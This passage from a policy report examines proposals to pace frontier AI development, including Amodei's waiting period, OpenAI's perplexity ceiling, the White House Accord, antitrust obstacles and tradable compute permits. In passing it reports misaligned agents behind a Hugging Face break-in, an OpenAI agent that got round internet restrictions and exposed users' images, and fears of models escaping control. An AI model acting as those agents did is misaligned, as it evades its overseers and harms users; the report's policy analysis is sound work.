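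He would rather start immediately with cruder rules. One would keep models made in the last six months out of AI research. Another would hold compute spending on AI research to 10% of its level at the end of 2026. This spending limit would not loosen as companies bought more chips, unlike a limit set as a percentage of the chips they own. If the government applied it to the industry's combined spending, it would be a group cap.

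### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Dario Amodei heads a company that would have to obey pacing rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about pacing. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer because AI increasingly helps to build AI. The second was that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have been pointless because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the danger.

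Amodei proposed three steps in September. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. He acknowledged that some agreements between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American competition law may treat them as agreements to restrict output.

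Embedded evaluators matter for any limit, individual or shared, because without them a company can claim to have slowed down when it hasn't. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, and report incidents. He cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. An outsider with a company laptop sees more than one who sends in questions, but may still miss a training job that nobody mentioned. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could also tap the network inside a data centre, though this would reduce customers' privacy unless technical safeguards prevented it.

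Amodei said Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by December. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI was by then allowing "at least some form" of them.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a law covering frontier developers only:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
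2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test every frontier model, and the government may block a release, a training run or internal use that puts the public at unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involved.
5. The government paces the frontier by means of capability thresholds.

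*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposed speed limit. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to write routine code and speed up their chips, so the law needs a line somewhere between that and full self-improvement. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. During that time, a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not "be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

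Under the pacing principle, Amodei prefers "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" to capping compute. The block would apply if a model's safety and security had not improved to match its capabilities. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Diario TI notes that Amodei suggests no values. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether the rule would slow any developer down.

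The wait and the thresholds apply to each model separately, however many companies are training models, so neither principle limits the industry's total. The September phrase about limits on the rate of progress could cover a shared total, but it could equally mean everyone adopts the same waiting period, which fits the November principles better. Amodei also says that complying with the law should not shield a company from liability for the harm it causes.

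### What a waiting period would buy

Anthropic is trying a milder version of the waiting period on itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) lists other measures by the company. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following. It trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make them harder to steal, and it has dealt with more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Diario TI reports that Amodei calls these measures experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them.

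Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, ran the proposals through its forecasting model. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027 delayed the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait throughout, the delays were about two and four weeks, respectively. Moving one training run back by six weeks delayed progress by only two or three days, although he thinks that is a slight underestimate. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic continues its smaller research projects in the meantime.

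Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait for a new model, researchers keep using the previous one, which is only slightly behind. The total delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait applies to each new generation of models.

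The two estimates broadly agree, but both come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Lifland also generously assumed that every small improvement to a model would have to wait. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps. If the estimates are roughly right, the 60-day rule would gain about a third of a year, while Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two".

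### OpenAI's ceiling on intelligence

OpenAI's leaders have also asked for limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry slowdown on 6 September, the day the company reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026). A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a ceiling on how far a superintelligence may surpass human intelligence, to be raised as confidence in safety grows. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They also wanted common safety standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. But they did not explain how anyone would enforce the ceiling or mention government, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展*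 (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

A ceiling on intelligence requires a way to measure it, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the next piece of text is as uncertain for the model as a choice among eight equally likely pieces, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI published its own models' figures as a first step and conceded that they would give competitors a clearer idea of where it stands. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, knowing where rivals stand can make a race more dangerous.

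Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the figures but raised two objections. First, perplexity measures only what a model gains in the first stage of training, not what it gains afterwards, for instance by learning to reason step by step. OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which appeared almost three years apart, so a ceiling on perplexity would have allowed nearly all the progress in between. Second, companies cut text into different pieces and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Pachocki has acknowledged both problems, which are serious for a limit that several rivals are supposed to share. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its private code.

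OpenAI has also slowed down, usually after an incident. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. That pause followed several incidents, according to 凤凰网, including one in which an agent got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, which exposed users' images. OpenAI said the pause had put it at some competitive disadvantage.

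OpenAI, like Anthropic, has kept the right to respond to rivals. Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection.

### The White House Accord

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He still signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord commits each company to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor then repeats the check, and an independent committee of the company's board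 oversees the auditors' reports.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the Accord is not legally binding. It has no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, and does not settle what the auditors must test or who they should be. It also does not limit compute, capability, speed or risk, either for one company or for all of them together. It is weaker than a target, as this report defines the term, because it gives the signatories no total to aim at.

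Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the same January date. The auditors could check compliance with a shared limit if Congress ever set one. But each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. This matters more under a shared limit, where one company's false count would use up some of its rivals' share.

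### The critics

Some critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. In June Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on arms-control treaties. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American that he did not think the suggestion was "a genuine call to slow down".

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises more specific doubts about the delay Anthropic announced in November. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its precautions are good enough. Its prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already listed a delay of more than a month as a business risk. The company also released new models ten days before its shares began trading. The blogger accepts that Anthropic postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also questions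 whether investors welcomed the pause, because a major index was adding the shares that day, which forced index funds to buy them.

His complaint about verification is the strongest of these. It also applies to the 14-day wait, because Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Embedded evaluators could address the complaint, but only if they are allowed to publish what they find.

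Others object to the regulation itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that Amodei spoke at length about keeping AI under control but didn't address how to control the officials who could switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and "close the club behind them". Amodei's exemption for smaller companies addresses only part of this concern, since a start-up that reached the frontier would face every requirement at once. A group cap would make the problem worse if the existing companies held all the shares of the cap.

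The same article reports that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's first essay. The releases show how little a general endorsement commits a company to, though they don't prove that Google is training any faster.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, especially if the government does it badly. They recommend that the government prepare now but act only if automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk. The government would then encourage companies to move resources into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

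Critics on the other side think these proposals do far too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about keeping liability and letting states go further than federal law, but considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

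Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he believes careful companies can make the risks very small. Lifland disagrees mostly about how long that would take. He thinks getting the risks that low would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would last, and no rule that binds only American companies could provide that much time.

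## Would competition law allow developers to agree on a limit?

Most of the pacing proposals need a government to impose them, and none has. Frontier developers could instead agree on a limit among themselves. In the United States, such an agreement could well be illegal, even if the developers had good reasons for it. Four subscribers to AI services are suing on that theory.

### Agreements that are illegal in themselves

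Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing each agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, or in themselves. A plaintiff who proves that competitors made one of these agreements doesn't have to prove that it did any damage, and the court won't consider the competitors' reasons for making it. According to Felstead, courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se.

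An agreement to slow down AI development looks a lot like a restriction of output. If four developers hold back their next models, customers get worse models than competition would have given them. A cap on compute restricts an input rather than the models themselves, but the effect on customers is similar. The cap can also make the developers who agree to it richer, as in the $100 billion race, and judges have good reason to be suspicious when rivals profit from doing less.

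A private group cap might raise other problems, because dividing the total into shares resembles dividing a market, and members who check one another's compute use would be exchanging commercially sensitive information.

### The engineers' safety argument

In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an association of engineers defended an ethics rule that banned competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their own profession.

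AI developers who agreed to slow down would make much the same argument. They might have a stronger case if they could show that their agreement helps competition, for instance because a common safety test lets customers compare models they couldn't otherwise judge. A limit on total compute seems unlikely to help customers compare models.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly affect people who never bought anything from them. But a badly designed bridge can also injure people who never hired the engineer, and the court still struck down the engineers' rule.

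Felstead and Holland & Knight agree that a pacing agreement is legally dangerous, but they differ about where the companies would lose. Holland & Knight thinks the outcome depends on whether the court applies the per se rule, under which no safety justification is likely to help. The firm therefore puts great weight on how companies frame their agreement. Companies that jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables would look very different in court from companies that promise to slow down together.

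Felstead gives the companies a somewhat better chance of avoiding the per se rule. Courts may decline to apply it when they have little experience with a type of agreement, or when a product can't exist unless competitors agree on some rules. The Supreme Court used the second reason in NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), a case about the NCAA's rules for televising college football, though the NCAA still lost. That reason doesn't fit AI models well, since they exist without any shared limit. Lack of experience is a better argument, because courts have hardly dealt with coordinated pauses. But Felstead warns that companies could avoid the per se rule and still lose, because the court might refuse to count safety as a benefit to competition. This warning seems right, so careful drafting alone may not be enough.

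### The better the pact, the better the evidence

The design of an agreement also matters. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told about the failure and pause work on similar models until adequate safeguards are in place.

Companies that each decide for themselves whether to pause face little legal risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. A contract between the companies is much riskier. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would tell all of them when to stop. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct contract, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

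A group cap would link the companies even more closely. Under a cap of 40 units, every unit one developer uses is unavailable to the others, even if nobody fails a test.

Felstead points out a conflict between making a pause work and making it lawful. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would give each company a reason to trust the others, but a plaintiff could also use them as strong evidence that the companies had an agreement.

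### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in a federal court in northern California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that a slowdown would make those subscriptions less valuable.

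The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably on the day it appeared. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs also trace the coordination back to July, when AI companies' staff published the pacing letter.

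Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan reports that the plaintiffs argue the request for a waiver proves the companies understood they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one proves intent. If a court accepts this argument, executives will have a strong reason not to discuss their legal doubts in public.

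The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. Suppose a court found that an illegal slowdown had made 10 million subscriptions worth $2 a month less for a year. The loss would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million. (These figures are invented.)

The plaintiffs argue, as in the engineers' case, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not claim that the companies' fears about safety are fake. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

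They also call Amodei's plan a shortcut that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". This criticism has some merit, because if companies set their own collective limit, each can point to the limit when something goes wrong, and nobody outside the group can punish a breach. It applies much less to a legal cap that leaves every company liable for the harm it causes. Collective restraint and individual accountability are compatible, but the rules have to require both.

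The companies did not immediately comment on the lawsuit. Altman's earlier statement suggests that OpenAI thought its safety work was already lawful, since he saw no need to wait for an exemption. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case. That ruling does not decide whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

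Plaintiffs may find it hardest to prove that an agreement existed. Felstead, citing the Supreme Court's decision in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), notes that companies do not break Section 1 merely by watching and following one another. The public statements reported in the press contain no compute limit, release date or penalty. Google's four frontier releases since mid-October don't look much like a slowdown either. Lehane's remark could matter more than the essay, because it raises the question of what the companies discussed during those weeks.

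The same companies also face a lawsuit, alongside Meta, for developing AI too fast. On 12 November, nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026).

### Four routes to a slowdown

Developers have safer ways to slow down than signing a contract with one another, but most of these would not produce a group cap.

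| Route | Risk under Section 1 | Could it create a group cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company acts alone | Low | No |
| Companies share safety research | Low for research, high for an added limit on output | No |
| Government grants a limited exemption | Depends on what the exemption covers | Only if it covers limits as well as information |
| Government imposes the cap | Very low | Yes |

**Acting alone.** Anthropic's delay in November fits this route, because the company did not wait for its rivals. The legal risk rises when a company makes its restraint depend on theirs. In June, according to Felstead, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. A conditional promise like this is a sensible way out of a race, but it also looks like an offer that rivals could accept.

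In an older example, OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead argues that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help. The two might then have an agreement to restrict output.

**Sharing safety research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects competitors that do research together. Courts must judge these joint ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of their venture can limit any damages to the actual loss. In the invented subscription case, damages would be $240 million instead of $720 million. If the companies win, they may also recover their lawyers' fees.

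Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover joint work on safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models. But the Act may not protect a pause, because its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict how members market, distribute or provide their products. Holland & Knight also describes the Act's protection as partial. Felstead suggests that Congress amend the Act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, end after a set time and remain open to review. A permanent cap on the industry's compute would not meet those conditions.

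In 2015, Congress passed a narrow antitrust exemption that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute used it as a model for a draft bill, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, which would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce the risks of frontier models. Even if Congress passed the bill, companies would have trouble defending a shared limit as an exchange of information.

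Senators have also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill, Gold reported in September (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). The Buist plaintiffs, who sued the day after that report, noted that Congress had still not enacted an exemption.

Antitrust officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law can accommodate safety work and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who once led the same division, said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit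 it. That may be true of sharing information about a security flaw, but it is much less reassuring for companies that want to agree on how fast to develop AI.

The FTC and the Justice Department could also publish guidance. In December 2024, they withdrew the joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. Those guidelines offered a "safety zone" to some research partnerships if at least three independent research efforts elsewhere could serve as close substitutes. A pact that included every frontier developer would not have qualified, because no independent efforts would remain. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work, Felstead reports. A company can also ask the Justice Department in advance how it would respond to a particular plan.

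But guidance would not stop a lawsuit like Buist, because private plaintiffs can sue whatever the agencies think. A new administration can also reverse the guidance.

Some critics oppose an exemption altogether. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one a ruse. Felstead wants clearer protection for safety work but also opposes any general exemption, because he thinks companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. Amodei's request was narrower than either criticism might suggest. He asked for permission to hold certain conversations, and that permission would not let the companies adopt a cap.

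**A cap imposed by government** would largely remove the antitrust problem, because developers that obey a binding legal limit are not conspiring with one another. But the limit must be binding. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co. (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved. A voluntary pledge such as the White House Accord would therefore be a poor legal basis for a cap, even with the president's signature on it.

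Congress has several AI safety bills to choose from, including a draft that Anthropic has circulated privately, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

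Legislation is the legally safest route to a group cap, but it also needs the most political agreement. Anthropic's bill would judge one model at a time, so it contains no group cap. Congress had not passed any federal AI law by mid-October, and in November Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the proposal as an early, private draft.

### Europe's exception for consumers

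Developers that sell their models in Europe also have to comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies that restrict competition in the EU's internal market. The treaty's examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A cap on training compute could fall into most of these categories.

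Article 101(3) allows an exception if an agreement meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
3. It contains no restriction that the benefit doesn't require.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

Two decisions by the European Commission suggest how competition law might treat an agreement among AI developers to accept a limit. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement among manufacturers to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient washing machines. The agreement removed products from the market, but it reduced pollution and saved customers money on electricity. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better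 than the law required.

An AI pact would resemble the washing-machine agreement in purpose and the car makers' agreement in form. The hardest condition to satisfy would be that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. Washing-machine buyers could see the saving on their bills, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber would get a less capable product in return for a lower chance of a disaster. Under the EU's 2023 regulation on joint research, which Felstead quotes, consumers are expected to benefit from more research and quicker launches, but pacing would deliberately delay launches.

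Still, European law has an explicit exception that developers could invoke, and it has covered an agreement to stop selling harmful products. But Article 101 can also apply to looser coordination. According to Berger's *Emerging antitrust risks in the expanded use of AI*, competitors that use the same pricing algorithm will probably break Article 101 under the Commission's guidelines, even if they never agree with each other directly. Separate contracts with a shared auditor might therefore protect AI developers even less in the EU than in California.

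## How would tradable compute permits under one total work?

A government that imposed a group cap would avoid most of the antitrust trouble, but it would still have to decide how much compute each developer gets. Tradable permits leave much of that decision to the developers. The regulator issues permits that add up to the cap, and a developer that wants more compute buys permits from one that is willing to use less. The European Union has limited carbon emissions this way since 2005. In February 2026, Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposed a version for AI in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*.

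### From the covered runs to the fine

The regulator must specify which training runs need permits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that would rise over time so that it would affect only the few companies capable of frontier training runs. Heim and Koessler want such thresholds to identify models for closer examination, but not to determine on their own what precautions a model needs. A permit scheme relies on compute more heavily, because it charges for every unit.

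Suppose one permit covers 10^26 FLOP and the regulator issues 100 permits for the coming year. A million A100 chips would need about a year to do that much computing at their full rated speed, and longer in practice. The total is a political choice and can rise over time. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* imagines the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence to 2040. The group recommends this scenario and calls it "Plan A". *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, quotes the scenario's cap, which lets the production of compute and robots grow fourfold each year. At that rate, a cap of 100 units would become 6,400 after three years.

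The regulator could then give the permits away in proportion to past use, which economists call grandfathering. If four developers used 40, 30, 20 and 10 units last year and the regulator wants a 10% cut, they receive 36, 27, 18 and 9. A newcomer receives nothing, and developers who expect the rule have a reason to use more compute beforehand.

An auction treats newcomers and existing developers alike and raises money. At an invented price of $200 million a permit, 100 permits would bring in $20 billion. Christoph would spend the revenue on auditing and safety evaluation in countries that lack them, while Plan A would pay it out to citizens. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare the Plan A version to a tax on capital that funds a basic income. They think the permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because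 companies must buy them before building the hardware.

After the auction, developers can trade. If one developer's last unit of compute is worth $150 million to it and another would gain $300 million from an extra unit, a sale at $200 million leaves both better off, and the total is still 100.

Christoph suggests enforcing the cap with random audits and escalating penalties. The fines would have to be large enough to make up for the breaches that audits miss. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, which gives auditors a starting point, but a developer with its own data centres keeps its own records. Losing access to chips might be a stronger sanction than a fine. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would allow only developers that accept oversight to accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run.

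### Fewer permits for safer developers

Christoph would not charge every developer the same number of permits per unit of compute. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and the regulator would turn their findings into a weight:

permits needed = compute used × risk weight

With 100 permits and a weight of 1 for everyone, developers can use 100 units of compute. If they all improve their safeguards and earn a weight of 0.8, the same permits allow 100 / 0.8 = 125 units. If their safeguards all worsen and their weight rises to 1.25, the permits allow only 80. The scheme therefore caps weighted compute, so total physical compute can rise without the regulator issuing more permits.

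Trade can also raise total compute. If a developer with a weight of 1.25 sells 10 permits, it gives up 8 units of compute, but a buyer with a weight of 0.8 can use 12.5 units with the same permits.

All of this is fine if the weights are right. When a weight of 0.8 means 20% less expected harm per unit, 125 units carry the same risk as the original 100, so the scheme caps total risk. But if the better safeguards cut the harm by only 10%, 125 units carry 12.5% more risk than the original 100. A regulator worried about this could issue fewer permits as the average weight fell. For example, issuing 80 permits at a weight of 0.8 would hold physical compute at 100 units. Developers would then gain nothing if they all became safer together, though each would still gain by becoming safer than the others.

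The weights give developers a financial reason to invest in safeguards. A developer that uses 30 units and lowers its weight from 1 to 0.8 needs 24 permits instead of 30, which saves it $1.2 billion at $200 million each. But that saving is an equally good reason to pressure the evaluators. Christoph compares his weights to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans, which are also open to gaming, and concludes that imperfect pricing is still better than none. That seems right if the errors are random, but if commercial pressure pushes most of the weights down, the errors will loosen the cap.

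The weights could also account for a difference between carbon and AI. Replying to Sammet and Wale's proposal to tax the data and size of large models, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one, but the first company to train a more powerful model adds more risk than the companies that later train something similar. The reader suggested charging only for models near or above the state of the art, and charging more for more advanced ones. In a permit scheme, the regulator could give a run larger than any before it a weight of, say, 2.

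### A cap on inference that leaves training free

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, give the most detailed formula for AI permits, but they have a different aim. They want AI companies to use less energy, and they want smaller companies and universities to be able to compete. Their permits, which they call AI Allowances, cover the energy that a company uses for inference. Each year the regulator gives company i a free allocation:

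A_i = O_i × B × C_i

A_i is the number of allowances and O_i is the company's output in operations. B is a benchmark for the energy an efficient company needs per operation. C_i is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the regulator can reduce to punish past violations or monopolistic behaviour. A company that actually needs energy E_i per operation can perform F_i = A_i / E_i operations before it runs out of allowances.

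If two companies each have an output of 100, a benchmark of 0.9 and an assistance factor of 1, both get 90 allowances. One needs 1 unit of energy per operation, so it must buy 10 more allowances or serve fewer customers. The other needs only 0.75 units, so it uses 75 allowances and can sell 15.

Despite the paper's title, the formula does not fix a total. If every company doubles its output, the regulator hands out twice as many allowances. This makes the scheme closer to a tradable efficiency standard than to a group cap. Bornstein and Bedi leave output uncapped because they fear that companies would otherwise move abroad. The EU also uses efficiency benchmarks to hand out free carbon allowances, but under an overall cap that shrinks.

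The paper's main theoretical result is that a company uses less compute when it has to hold allowances. The model describes a company that performs x operations. More operations improve its results, but with diminishing returns, so the remaining shortfall is 1/x^k for some positive number k. Each operation costs a. The company maximises

−1/x^k − a × x

One more operation reduces the shortfall by k / x^(k+1). The company stops when that equals a, which gives

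x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

If allowances trade at a price b per operation, each operation really costs a + b. This is true even when the company got the allowance free, because it could have sold it. The best choice becomes

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company performs 10 operations without the scheme. If b is also 0.01, it performs about 7.1. The size of its free allocation determines whether the company gains or loses from the scheme, but doesn't change how many operations it performs. A company with allowances for 10 operations sells about 2.9 and is better off than without the scheme. With allowances for 5, it buys about 2.1 and is worse off.

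The algebra is correct but proves little. It takes a positive price b as given, and a tax of b per operation would have the same effect. It doesn't show what the price would be for a given number of allowances. If the regulator issued more allowances than companies wanted to use, b would fall to zero and the company would go back to 10 operations.

The model also treats the free allocation as fixed, but in the proposed scheme it depends on recent output, so using more compute this year would earn a company more allowances later. If each operation earns the company 0.9 of the allowance needed for another, the effective price per operation is only about 0.001 instead of 0.01, and the company cuts back from 10 operations to about 9.5.

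Bornstein and Bedi leave training out because they think capping all AI compute would be unrealistic and would damage research. Inference earns the companies' revenue and also accounts for much of their energy use. Limiting only inference is a sensible way to save electricity, but pacing AI development requires limiting training instead. The AI Futures Project's August proposal would leave less compute for training by reserving a minimum share for customers.

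How much this matters depends on how easily a company can move its chips from one use to the other. In a filing cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" but warns that some infrastructure may turn out to be poorly suited to new needs. In the paper's economic model, a developer starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the compute devoted to it. If a cap on inference freed 20 of those 45 percentage points and the developer moved them all to capabilities research, that research would go √(70/50) ≈ 1.18 times as fast, an 18% increase under a scheme meant to restrain AI companies.

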